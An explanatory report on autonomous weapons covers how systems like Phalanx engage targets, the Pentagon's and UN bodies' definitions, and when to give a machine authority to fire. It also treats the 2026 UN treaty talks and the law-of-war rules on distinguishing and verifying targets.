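# When a military system may act on its own sensor data: setting, approving and withdrawing a machine's authority to decide

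## What it means to let a machine act on its own sensor data

Some weapons can find a target with their own sensors and fire at it without a person's prior approval. An early example is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots at missiles in the last seconds before they would hit a ship. The US Navy installed it aboard the carrier USS Coral Sea in 1980. Most early weapons of this kind defended a ship or a base. Armed forces and manufacturers have since added similar functions to missiles and drones that go out and search for targets. Governments have been discussing rules for such weapons since 2014.

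One proposal is to give the machine conditional permission to fire. Before the mission, people set an evidence threshold, which is the standard the sensor data must meet, and an engagement envelope, which is a set of limits on time, place, type of target and conditions. The machine may attack when the data meet the threshold and the situation falls within the envelope. Otherwise it holds fire or refers the decision to a person. It reports what it did, and it stops when a person tells it to. This permission is a decision right, which people grant in advance for one defined action and can withdraw. Whether they should grant it at all is a separate question, but navies have used a simple version of this arrangement for decades.

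### One engagement by a ship's gun

Phalanx is a close-in weapon system, the last layer of a ship's defence. Kunstmann (2025), in *Close-in Weapons Systems*, writes that the Navy created such systems to respond faster than humans can. The U.S. Navy's official fact file *MK 15* (2021) lists the tasks the gun performs itself: search, detection, evaluation, tracking, engagement and "kill assessment", or judging whether the shots destroyed the target.

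An engagement (the use of the weapon from selecting a target to the weapon's effect) starts when the search radar picks up an echo. The computer uses successive echoes to keep a running estimate, called a track, of the object's range, speed, heading and altitude.

This gun classifies objects and assesses the threat they pose in almost a single step. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, describes three checks: whether the object is coming closer, whether its predicted path would end at the ship, and whether its speed falls inside a set band. Objects outside the band do not trigger the gun, although operators can adjust the band by hand. When several objects pass all three checks, close-in systems generally engage the most imminent threat first.

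These checks do not establish what the object is. Larger air defence systems often add identification friend or foe, a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. SIPRI notes that close-in guns rarely have it, and that in practice it can only confirm that an aircraft is friendly. An aircraft that does not answer may be hostile, civilian, or friendly with a broken transmitter.

Once an object passes, the mount swings round and a second, narrower radar takes over the track at roughly 8 kilometres. The gun fires when the target is roughly 2 kilometres away. The Navy training text *Close-In Weapon System Radar* puts slower anti-ship missiles at about Mach 0.9 and faster ones above Mach 2. At sea level, the slower missile covers the 6 kilometres between handover and firing in about 20 seconds, and a missile at Mach 2 covers them in about 9. While the gun fires, the radar tracks both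 the outgoing rounds and the target. The computer uses this to correct the aim, then determines whether the threat has gone.

A person can be involved at several points in this sequence. The training text describes manual and automatic modes and two panels for running the gun, a local one and a remote one in the ship's Combat Information Center. The manufacturer's page, RTX's *Last line of defense*, adds that control stations on the current version let operators see and identify a target before engagement.

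| Step | Where a person can stand |
|---|---|
| Before any target appears | A commander decides to activate the gun and chooses the mode. Operators set the speed band. On many air defence systems, crews also load the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft. |
| Detection and tracking | An operator watches at a panel. The machine needs no approval to search or track. |
| Classification and threat assessment | The computer applies the checks. On the current version an operator can also look at the object through a camera, if there is time. |
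| Firing | In manual mode the panel shows "recommend fire" and the operator fires. In automatic mode the gun fires unless the operator overrides it. |
| Assessment of the result | The computer decides whether to go on. The operator can break off. |

The lower rows give a person less control than they appear to. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, argues that a formal requirement for human approval can in practice become a time-limited veto when the system runs at machine speed. With 9 seconds between handover and firing, most of what a person can contribute comes at the stage in the top row, before there is a target.

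### Three classes of system

Much of the vocabulary in this field comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. The directive classifies systems by who selects the target, regardless of how intelligent the machine is.

A semi-autonomous system "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The machine may still find, track and rank candidate targets, time the shot, and steer itself to impact. A heat-seeking missile that a pilot fires at a chosen aircraft is semi-autonomous, even though nobody guides it after launch.

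An autonomous weapon system, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised system is also autonomous, though people often treat it as only partly so. It selects and engages targets by itself, but it is designed so that operators can step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches the classes to a popular shorthand: human in the loop for semi-autonomous, on the loop for supervised, and out of the loop for full autonomy.

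In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), former deputy defense secretary Robert Work distinguishes semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons by the order of events. A person chooses the target before activating a semi-autonomous weapon, whereas an autonomous weapon selects the target after a person activates it. By that test, Phalanx in automatic mode is an operator-supervised autonomous system. In manual mode it works like a semi-autonomous one, but for approval purposes the U.S. Department of Defense counts a system with both modes as autonomous.

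The hard cases concern the term "specific target group", which covers a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank. In an example from Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, the definition does not settle whether a person selected those targets. A White House memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, so anyone relying on the 2023 wording should check which edition is in force.

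Other bodies use different definitions, and none has international agreement. A group of government experts has worked on one under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular types of arms. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's provisional draft from December, refers to systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target". The added verb "identify" might matter, since a device that reacts to weight or heat does not obviously identify anything. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations meeting transcript. Delegations also argued over the word "lethal". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, lists Brazil, Norway and Switzerland among those who consider it unnecessary, partly because the law of war does not classify weapons by whether they kill.

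Campaign groups define autonomous weapons more broadly. PAX's *Increasing Complexity* (2023) counts any weapon that detects a target and applies force based on sensor inputs rather than direct human input. That seems to include landmines, which the Pentagon's directive expressly excludes. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the term should also cover software that fuses sensor feeds and assigns targets to many drones at once, because that software, rather than the munition, increasingly chooses the target.

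### Target profiles

A weapon of this kind needs a rule that turns sensor readings into a decision to fire. In a 2019 paper, Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British organisation that promotes public scrutiny of weapons, calls this rule a target profile, meaning the set of conditions under which the system will apply force. A pattern of data represents the target. Many landmines use weight, some torpedoes use sound, and certain anti-armour munitions use the shape of a heat source. Phalanx uses approach, path and speed.

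Moyes compares this with ordinary artillery. A gunner chooses the place and time of a strike, having judged that the target is there. Someone who deploys a weapon with a target profile specifies what to strike, and the sensor data determine exactly where and when.

The profile never matches the intended targets exactly. An anti-personnel mine might go off under anything heavier than 10 kilograms, which includes soldiers, children and livestock. An anti-vehicle mine set to 150 kilograms excludes most of those, but a tractor can still set it off as well as a tank. A loose profile therefore tends to produce wrong engagements, which are attacks on something that was not a lawful or intended target. Tightening the profile tends to produce missed threats, because a real target whose readings are slightly wrong will fail to match.

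How much the mismatch matters depends on where the weapon is, as two American designs that Work describes show. CAPTOR, which the Navy fielded in 1979, was a torpedo in a capsule anchored to the deep sea floor. It listened for submarines of a particular acoustic type and could attack without further human action. Work rates the risk of an unintended attack as extremely low because the sonar ignored surface ships, there were no civilian objects at that depth, and friendly submarines knew to stay away. LOCAAS was a small flying munition built to hunt missile launchers on land. It compared what it sensed with a library of approved targets and would not attack anything that didn't match. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon declined to field it because officials worried that the risk of hitting the wrong thing grew with the length of the search and the size of the search area, which could reach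 62 square miles or more.

An evidence threshold means little without its envelope, the conditions under which the machine may act. The same sensor pattern can be strong evidence of an attack on a warship in the open ocean but weak evidence of one near an airport.

### Authority, permission and evidence

Calling a weapon "authorised to fire" conflates legal authority, the state of some software and the result of a test on sensor data. Legal authority belongs to people. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, starts an essay on electronic warfare for the Modern War Institute at West Point from the premise that commanders and operators possess authority and autonomous weapons do not. The Pentagon's policy likewise makes the people who authorise, direct or operate the system responsible for taking care and obeying the law of war. In 2019, according to Work, the states in the weapons convention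 agreed that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of force.

The machine has a permission state, which is the set of actions its software may carry out at a given moment without new human input. A technician could in principle inspect this state. The evidence threshold is the test that moves the software from one permission state to another. On a ship, the captain exercises authority by deciding to allow automatic fire, the mode setting fixes which permissions the software can reach, and the three checks on the track determine whether it may now shoot.

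Any one of these can be present without the others. If a sailor leaves the gun in automatic mode after the captain has ordered it into standby, the software has a permission with no authority behind it. If the captain allows automatic fire but the radar is faulty, the software has authority but may never reach the threshold for firing. A contact might also pass every check while flying through a corridor that the captain has closed to fire, in which case the attack is forbidden even though the evidence is sufficient.

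Oktenli would set a separate standard of evidence for each class of action, such as navigating, tracking a target, recommending an attack and carrying one out. Besides the target's identity, the standard might cover the health of the sensors, the age of the data, the accuracy of the weapon's own position and whether different sensors agree. A drone whose position data became unreliable could then lose permission to attack but keep permission to track or to fly home. The proposal has no test results to support it, and Oktenli says US test rules do not yet include measuring how a system's permissions change over time. Part of the idea is already policy, since Directive 3000.09 requires a system that cannot finish an engagement within its limits to "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input".

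People can also permit a machine to do much less on its own than its hardware could. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can reportedly carry out a whole attack by itself. In a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive described an operator making the final decision on each target.

### What already fires on its own data

Air defence is by far the largest group. In 2017 SIPRI found automatic air defence systems in at least 89 countries. The survey also covered 17 models of active protection system, which shield armoured vehicles by striking incoming rockets. All 17 were built to run the whole sequence without a person because there is so little time to respond. A system that takes 300 milliseconds to react can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if it was fired from at least 400 metres away.

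Weapons that seek out targets were much rarer. Loitering munitions circle over an area before diving on a target. SIPRI counted four operational models that could find and attack targets by themselves, all Israeli. The best known, the Harpy, homes in on radar transmitters. The British Brimstone missile could search an assigned area for armoured vehicles. There were also three models of robotic sentry gun. The South Korean maker of one, the Super aEgis II, designed it to act with full autonomy. Prospective buyers feared mistakes and asked for safeguards, so the maker added a mode in which an operator must enter a password before the gun can fire. The maker reported that every customer used this mode.

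Those counts are nine years old, and it is harder to establish which systems have joined the list since. Ukrainian intelligence describes the V2U, a Russian drone in use since February 2025, as autonomous, and according to Just Security it can reportedly select and attack targets without an operator. Bondar and Mande, writing for CSIS, state that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and that Russia has come closest, but later in the same paper they write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Accounts of the Turkish Kargu-2 also conflict. Some analysts read a 2021 UN report as evidence that it attacked autonomously in Libya, but the manufacturer disputes this, and an engineer on the project told an author at CEPA, a Washington research institute, that the drone is not programmed to attack without human supervision. Outsiders who see a drone hit a truck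 cannot tell from the strike what the drone was permitted to decide on its own.

The technical change is the machine-learned classifier, software that has learned from many example images to sort new ones into categories. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* (2022) points out that older systems, except landmines, mostly worked at sea or in the air, where there is less to confuse a sensor. It adds that they were largely defensive and often stayed in one place, close to their operators. A classifier can use appearance instead of speed or weight, so a designer can write a profile for a type of vehicle on a road or in a village. This kind of automatic target recognition is now routine in Ukraine, according to Bondar and Mande. It does not by itself make a weapon autonomous, since a person may still approve each attack.

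Using a learned classifier changes what a commander can know about the profile. Anyone can work out what will set off a 150-kilogram pressure plate. But the boundary of a learned category isn't written in a form people can read, so the only way to find out what falls inside it is to test it, preferably in the kind of place where the weapon will operate. Classifiers also commonly return a score rather than a yes or no, so somebody has to choose the score at which the weapon may fire.

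## Whether to give the machine the decision at all

Choosing the score at which a weapon may fire assumes that it should fire on a score at all. There are four options for any use: a person approves each engagement, the machine acts unless a person vetoes it, the machine acts alone inside an engagement envelope, or the authorities forbid the use. Few people in the debate choose the same option for every weapon. Even the scientists who have proposed a treaty against autonomous weapons would let some systems shoot down missiles automatically.

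### The case for each option

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that includes scientists working on technical safeguards, wants a person to approve every engagement. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013), written for the group, proposes a treaty based on "a human decision for each single use of violent force". The commander would need enough information to tell combatants from noncombatants and to weigh the military gain against the harm, "without relying on machine assessment, target recognition or preprocessing of raw data", so clicking to approve a machine's suggestion would not be enough. A commander who lacked that information would have to hold fire.

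Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, reaches a similar view of ground combat from experience. In August 2009 Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers through a 27-hour firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that enemy fighters were closing in, snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised the gunners to fire, and they shot at the wrong location. A gunshot wounded one Ranger, and a ricochet nearly blinded another. Ramos thinks that software comparing the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions might have changed the outcome, but would not let software make the decision, on the grounds that AI computes but does not judge. A child crouching by a road, for example, may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and soldiers infer which from behaviour and context.

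The episode is weak evidence that people make fewer mistakes. A person made the wrong decision when every source agreed, and a machine working from the same reports might well have fired too. The episode is better evidence about responsibility, because Ramos told a superior at once whose decision it had been. Gubrud and Altmann's standard has a different weakness. A ship's crew sees a missile 20 kilometres away only as processed radar data, so under a strict rule against preprocessing they could not approve anything. Gubrud and Altmann avoid this by making an exception for missile defence, but the same problem arises in most fighting beyond eyesight.

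The case for a veto is that it keeps the machine's speed but lets a person stop it if they know something the sensors cannot show, for instance that a friendly aircraft is due back. Gubrud and Altmann accept this arrangement for defences against projectiles that arrive too fast for a human decision. They would require the system to protect a place or vehicle with people in it, and to give its operator "maximum time and opportunity to abort or intervene in an erroneous engagement".

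Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, replies that this kind of supervision fails under realistic conditions because operators tend to trust the machine, have less time to decide, and end up "rubber-stamping". In a 2026 paper, the group asks Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not cover time-critical defensive systems. Five seconds would prevent a purely reflexive click but would hardly be enough to check a picture of a street against a second source. The waiver also weakens the rule, since a commander under attack has the most reason to use it.

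Several governments defend the third option, letting the machine act alone inside set limits. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine-made transcript of a September 2026 meeting, Russia's delegate says such weapons have "big advantages" that could reduce harm in war. Russia accepts that human control matters but wants each state to choose what form it takes. ARI, though critical, also cites benefits identified by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon: fewer soldiers in danger, faster decisions, and missions that would otherwise be impossible.

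That case depends on the machine behaving inside its envelope as it did in tests. ARI argues that learned software often does not, because its accuracy can fall without warning when conditions differ from its training data. For example, a model trained on overhead images of Houston would do poorly on images of Russia or Germany. An envelope defined by a map square and a time limit would not prevent this failure, because the unfamiliar landscape is inside the square.

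US policy keeps all of these options open. The 2023 text of Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not mean that a human must approve each shot. ARI also quotes Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, calling for his department to adopt AI at "wartime speed".

The argument for forbidding a use need not depend on error rates. Gubrud and Altmann assert a human right not to face violent force "on the decision of a machine". If there is such a right, a machine that never chose the wrong target would still violate it. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would ban systems that select human targets and apply force to them, but for autonomous weapons generally would require effective supervision and timely deactivation. Human Rights Watch wants a treaty, and warned in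 *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that inaction by states would leave civilians "dangerously exposed".

Opponents reply that the existing law of war is enough. Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing arguments for additional restrictions, and India warned against stigmatising new technology. A more practical objection appears in Gubrud and Altmann's own paper. Converting a permitted weapon into a forbidden one could be as simple as throwing a software switch, and they consider it virtually impossible to verify that no such switch exists. They propose instead that inspectors check records after a suspicious attack. They also point out that states regularly respect the bans on dumdum bullets and blinding lasers, which have no compliance measures. This precedent is only partly reassuring, because those weapons offer much less military advantage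 than a drone that can hunt for targets by itself.

### How many seconds are left for a person

The usual reason for letting a machine decide to fire is speed, and the strength of that reason depends on how much time there is to respond. A missile that a ship's radar detects at 25 kilometres arrives in about 83 seconds if it travels at 300 metres per second, and in about 28 seconds at 900.

A person gets only part of that time. Suppose the sensors and computer need 10 seconds to detect, track and classify the missile. Suppose also that the ship's interceptor averages 600 metres per second and must meet the missile at least 3 kilometres out. The interceptor then needs 5 seconds to fly those 3 kilometres, and the time left for a person is:

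(detection range − 3 km) ÷ missile speed − 10 s − 5 s

These are round figures chosen for illustration, and a real system's would differ.

| Missile first seen at | Speed | Time to impact | Latest launch, after detection | Left for a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 km | 300 m/s | 83 s | 68 s | 58 s |
| 25 km | 900 m/s | 28 s | 19 s | 9 s |
| 10 km | 300 m/s | 33 s | 18 s | 8 s |
| 10 km | 900 m/s | 11 s | 3 s | none |

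In 58 seconds an officer can look at the track, check whether an aircraft is due and ask a colleague. Nine seconds is enough to answer yes or no to a question the officer has already thought about. Late detection reduces the time available as much as missile speed does, since a slow missile detected at 10 kilometres leaves about as little time as a fast one detected at 25. In the bottom row, even an automatic launch would come 7 seconds too late, so the ship would need a quicker, shorter-range weapon such as Phalanx.

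ARI's five seconds would fit within the times in the first three rows. A missile seen at 25 kilometres would also leave enough time at any speed up to 1,100 metres per second. Several missiles arriving together are a bigger problem. If there are four fast ones and one person considers them in turn, that person has a little over 2 seconds for each.

Gubrud and Altmann propose a necessity rule for their exception. Where a human reaction is possible, the system should hold its fire for a human decision "until imperative safety reasons compel an automatic response". Against the slow missile in the top row, a system that fires as soon as it has classified the target launches at 10 seconds and leaves the person no time to decide. Under the necessity rule, the same system would raise the alarm at 10 seconds and launch by itself at 68 seconds only if nobody had decided by then. The rule therefore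 gives the person 58 seconds to decide, with the same missile and interceptor.

A captain might object that waiting until the last moment leaves the ship no margin. Suppose the crew wants time to see whether the first interceptor has missed, which takes 3 seconds, and then launch another. The first must then leave by about 56 seconds, so the person has 46 seconds instead of 58. Against the fast missile at 25 kilometres, there is no time for a second attempt of this kind even if the machine fires at once. Somebody therefore has to decide how much margin counts as "imperative safety", because the necessity rule does not specify this.

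None of this applies to a target that is not approaching anyone. The defenders' survival does not depend on how quickly they attack a truck parked 25 kilometres away. If the truck is likely to stay for 20 minutes, a person has most of that time to look at it. If they wait too long, they may lose the target, but the delay does not put a ship at risk of being sunk, and they may get another chance.

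For targets of this kind, the argument from speed is about tempo. ARI describes the military reasoning that the side which observes, decides and acts faster than its opponent has a lasting advantage. Much of that gain comes from finding targets quickly, which software can do while people keep the decision. Maven, a Pentagon system that searches drone footage and other data, works this way. It can produce candidates faster than people can check them, and ARI notes that it remains unclear whether analysts in the 2026 war with Iran could assess its recommendations properly. But adding analysts can shorten that queue. If sixty candidates arrived each hour and each took ten minutes to check, ten analysts could keep up, whereas extra analysts would do far less for the ship with 9 seconds left.

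### When the link is gone

ARI considers lost communications the strongest operational case for autonomy. Jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its operator, who can then neither approve nor veto an attack. The drone must either attack on its own authority or hold fire. If an armed force always requires it to hold fire, its drones will be unable to attack wherever the enemy can jam them.

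The dilemma covers fewer cases than it seems to. If a person selected a particular ship or bridge before the link failed, the weapon can finish that attack without choosing a new target. Planners can select fixed targets before launch. A drone that is not authorized to attack can still keep watching, wait for the link to return, or fly home. The hard case is a moving target that no person has selected, in an area the enemy is jamming. Holding fire there is a military disadvantage because it gives the enemy's vehicles a refuge.

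Attacking without a communications link also carries risks. ARI points out that nobody can recall the weapon, so an unintended attack or an escalation is most likely when the human safeguard is missing. Jamming may also degrade satellite positioning, making the drone's estimate of its location less reliable. And if losing the link gives a weapon wider permission, the enemy can choose when human control ends by jamming the link.

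A commander could avoid that last problem by making sure that losing the link never gives a drone a new permission. The drone would attack alone under jamming only if the commander would have let it attack alone in the same place, against the same targets, with the link working. This makes the argument that a weapon should decide for itself because it may lose communications much weaker, since jamming explains why an army wants such a weapon but is not evidence that the weapon will choose well.

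### Authorising the attack in advance

If a fast engagement or a broken link leaves no time for a person to decide, people might decide beforehand. Devitt develops this idea most fully, as the advance control directive. It is modelled on medicine's advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments they want if they later become unable to decide. A commander would similarly record what a machine may do in situations where no person could follow events.

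In 2012 the philosopher Peter Asaro argued that whoever verifies a target and starts an attack must have time to deliberate, suitable training and good information, and must be personally accountable for the result. Devitt responds by proposing to meet those conditions before the mission instead of during it.

The work would begin with what Devitt calls advance control planning. Commanders and experts would study the system during its development, in simulations, in exercises and on operations. They would adjust the speed of each simulation to suit human attention, slowing it for a defence that reacts in seconds, so that people could examine each decision and the probabilities behind it, and speeding it up for an underwater vehicle that does almost nothing for weeks. For a swarm, they would run many risky scenarios and study how the results varied. People with the authority to do so would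 then decide which actions the system may take, with expert advice and without time pressure.

The captain of the ship with 9 seconds to decide might spend a day beforehand writing a directive for one engagement. It could permit automatic fire on objects with a specified speed and path, within a stated area of sea and during stated hours, and suspend that permission whenever a civilian flight is due. The directive would in effect combine an evidence threshold and an engagement envelope with the name of the person who approved them.

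Other proposals would encode commander's intent, the short statement of purpose that lets subordinates improvise when a plan fails. A good lieutenant ordered to stop the enemy crossing a river knows not to shell a column of refugees on the bridge, although the order does not mention refugees. A machine acting on intent would have to infer what the order leaves out, which takes the kind of judgement that Ramos says it lacks. A team can test a list of limits item by item, but intent is much harder to test because the machine has to interpret it in situations nobody listed.

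The medical analogy has weak points. Patients make choices about their own bodies, whereas a commander's directive affects people who never agreed to it. A doctor normally interprets a care directive at the bedside and can notice when the patient did not foresee the situation, whereas the machine would apply a control directive on its own.

Under Devitt's own conditions for moral responsibility, a person is responsible only for consequences that could have been foreseen. A directive would therefore make its author responsible only for the situations that planning had covered. If a drone met something new inside its envelope and killed the wrong people, the author could say that no simulation had shown it. A commander could partly solve this by accepting responsibility for everything inside the envelope, foreseen or not, and that might encourage smaller envelopes. Devitt presents the directive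 as a method, and leaves the specific prohibitions, operational limits and risk assessments to whoever writes one for a particular weapon.

Some governments already treat authorisation in advance as a form of human control. According to a United Nations transcript of the expert group's last session in September 2026, Turkey's delegate said that the group's text does not rule out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human authorised earlier. Gubrud and Altmann would reject this for most weapons because they want a named person to select each target using human judgement.

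### Where the UN talks stood at the end of 2026

No treaty settles whether to give a machine the decision. The main talks are under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus, so any of them can block a result. The text that the convention's expert group adopted in September 2026 took 30 days of formal meetings over three years. It describes what an autonomous weapon is, confirms that the law of war applies, calls for "control and human judgment", and lists measures to reduce risk and keep people accountable. Italy's delegate said that people might exercise this control and judgment "directly or indirectly", according to the United Nations transcript. The word "indirectly" probably leaves room for advance authorisation.

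The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, also recorded that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. Like the Pentagon's policy, the definition distinguishes a particular formation from a category of target, so an advance control directive that listed only types of vehicle would not make an autonomous weapon semi-autonomous.

Changes made in the final hours of the talks weakened the text. Every paragraph had stayed open until the end under the working rule in the GGE on LAWS draft that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, relays a report, based on anonymous sources, that American and Russian diplomats used the last 15 hours to remove wording that required "predictable and reliable" operation. Austria's delegate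 publicly confirmed part of the story, complaining that "a few delegations" had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had gone, but did not name the countries.

The Permanent Representation of Italy to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) called the result a positive signal at a time of deep geopolitical division. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found it incomplete but a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. A legal analysis, EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?"

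The General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, then added political pressure. On 29 October it voted by 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the convention's members to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The vote cannot compel those members to negotiate. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) lists the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel. A few days before the vote, Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, had proposed a negotiating mandate with 15 days of talks in each of 2027 and 2028 and a draft protocol at the end. A protocol is a binding addition to the convention, and states last adopted one in 2003.

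The convention's Review Conference met in Geneva in November and did not agree to start negotiating a treaty. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), it gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate" an international instrument. States will decide whether the instrument will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework only after the drafting ends. The United States argued for voluntary norms, and Russia said existing law already covers these weapons. American diplomats had said in September that the group needed more time on how existing rules apply and on when a modified system needs a new review.

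Switzerland, which presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward", but the ICRC regretted it. During the conference, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) had urged states to act at once to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. Three days after the conference closed, the ICRC's president told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond the limits of human control (ICRC, 2026).

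Many states support a treaty, but fewer than the October vote suggests, because that resolution called for "an instrument" without saying that it must be binding. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a count of 98 for a binding instrument, but JURIST describes that count as including states that are merely open to negotiating one. Until at least the end of 2028, therefore, each government will mostly choose among the four options for itself, within the law of war that already binds it.

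### Questions that sort a use

The people making that choice can consider each proposed use separately, such as a ship's defence against missiles or a drone's search for vehicles near a town, and ask the following questions in order.

1. Could the target profile match a person? The ICRC and Gubrud and Altmann would then forbid the machine to select the target. A government that rejects their rule still has to deal with Ramos's crouching child, which is a strong reason to require approval of each attack.

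2. Has a person already selected this particular target? If so, a human decision exists, and the weapon may finish the attack after losing its link, provided that the target and its surroundings have not changed.

3. How much time is left for a person after processing and flight, in the worst case the system is meant to handle? If there is enough to look and decide, a person should approve each engagement.

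4. If there is too little time, what does holding fire cost? If the answer is a truck that drives away, the machine can hold fire. If people on the ship will die, there is a case for automatic fire with a veto, delayed for as long as the necessity rule allows.

5. Can the supervisor learn anything in the time available that the machine does not already have? Where the answer is no, the veto is nominal, and officials should judge the use as if the machine were acting alone.

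6. Can the people who grant the permission predict what the machine will meet inside the envelope, for as long as the permission lasts? In the deep water where CAPTOR lay, they largely could, which is why acting alone was defensible there. On a road outside a town they usually cannot, and they should forbid the machine to attack alone there.

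## What the law of war requires before an attack

None of these choices changes the law that applies when the weapon fires. The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It does not mention autonomous weapons, but it places duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and they keep those duties when software picks the target. An attack means violence against the enemy "whether in offence or in defence", so firing a ship's gun at a missile is also an attack.

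The United States, India, Iran, Israel, Pakistan and Turkey are not parties to the Protocol. They must still obey customary law, which consists of the rules that states generally follow because they accept them as legally binding. In *Out of the Loop* (2013), Schmitt and Thurnher, both then at the US Naval War College, conclude that most of the Protocol's rules on attacks are customary law, although lawyers dispute the status of a few.

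### Telling a military target from a civilian one

An attacker may aim only at combatants and military objectives. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". An object can make that contribution by its nature, location, purpose or use. A warship does so by its nature, whereas a hotel where troops are sleeping does so by its use, and only while they are there.

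Sensor data can satisfy this duty only where an object's physical properties are a reliable guide to its legal status, and how reliable they are varies greatly between targets.

| Target | What sensors can show | What else its legal status depends on | How fast the status can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile in flight | Speed, height and a path that ends at the ship | Almost nothing, if it really is a missile | Hardly at all before impact |
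| Air defence radar | A signal that matches a known enemy system | Whether destroying it still brings an advantage | Usually slowly |
| Truck | Model, heat and direction of travel | Who is using it, and for what | Within minutes |
| Person who may be surrendering | Outline, posture, perhaps a weapon | What the person intends, and whether they are wounded | Within seconds |

The main risk with the missile is mistaking something else for it. No airliner flies at Mach 2, but a slow anti-ship missile travels at roughly an airliner's speed, so speed alone is weaker evidence for identifying one. The radar is also fairly safe to classify because the weapon detects the signal that makes the radar a target.

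A sensor could identify a truck's model correctly and still lead to an unlawful attack. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) gives the example of a weapon designed to attack utility trucks that soldiers have taken over. Civilians fleeing in similar trucks could trigger it. The ICRC therefore wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons from targeting people and limit them to objects that are military by nature.

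People are the hardest targets to judge. A soldier putting down a rifle to surrender may look, to a sensor, much like one about to raise it and shoot. Better detection would not fully solve this, because states disagree on what the signals mean. According to the ICRC, France and Belgium treat a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a wish to negotiate.

Article 41 forbids attacks on anyone who has surrendered or is defenceless through wounds or sickness, and Article 40 forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The ICRC (2026) warned in an August working paper that anti-personnel autonomous weapons might break Article 40 as well as Article 41. The danger is greatest with a swarm, because many weapons that cannot recognise surrender could together kill everyone who tries to surrender.

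Schmitt and Thurnher reply that the law cannot require more of machines than of people. Pilots fire missiles at aircraft far beyond the range of sight, where they could not see any gesture, and nobody seriously claims that such missiles are unlawful in themselves. This is a fair point about aircraft, but it is less convincing for a soldier on foot 50 metres away, whose raised hands a human attacker would normally see.

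### Verifying the target

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. Feasible means practically possible, given both humanitarian and military considerations. States negotiating the Protocol rejected a draft that would have required attackers to "ensure" correct identification. Attackers therefore breach this duty when they omit a feasible check, but not automatically when they misidentify a target.

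Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, divides verification into four tasks. The attacker must gather information, assess its reliability, decide the object's legal status, and confirm that the object about to be struck is the one examined in the first three tasks. Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, calls the last task individuation.

Before launching the Harpy, an Israeli drone that homes in on radars, people decide that hostile air defence radars are lawful targets, compile a library of their signals and set how certain a match must be. The drone then searches for signals and compares them with the library to confirm that a particular radar matches. It strikes at once, so it has little chance to lose track of the radar.

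Sari contrasts this with a more ambitious use of the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that recognises targets in camera images. Normally, a person assigns each bomb its target. Sari imagines sending one to search an area for both mobile air defence systems and artillery. The bomb would have to classify each vehicle by learned visual features, rank those that qualified and track the one it chose until impact. It could verify a target only as reliably as those features matched the legal category. If the software also adjusted its own profile during use, it would begin to change the legal decision that people thought they had already made.

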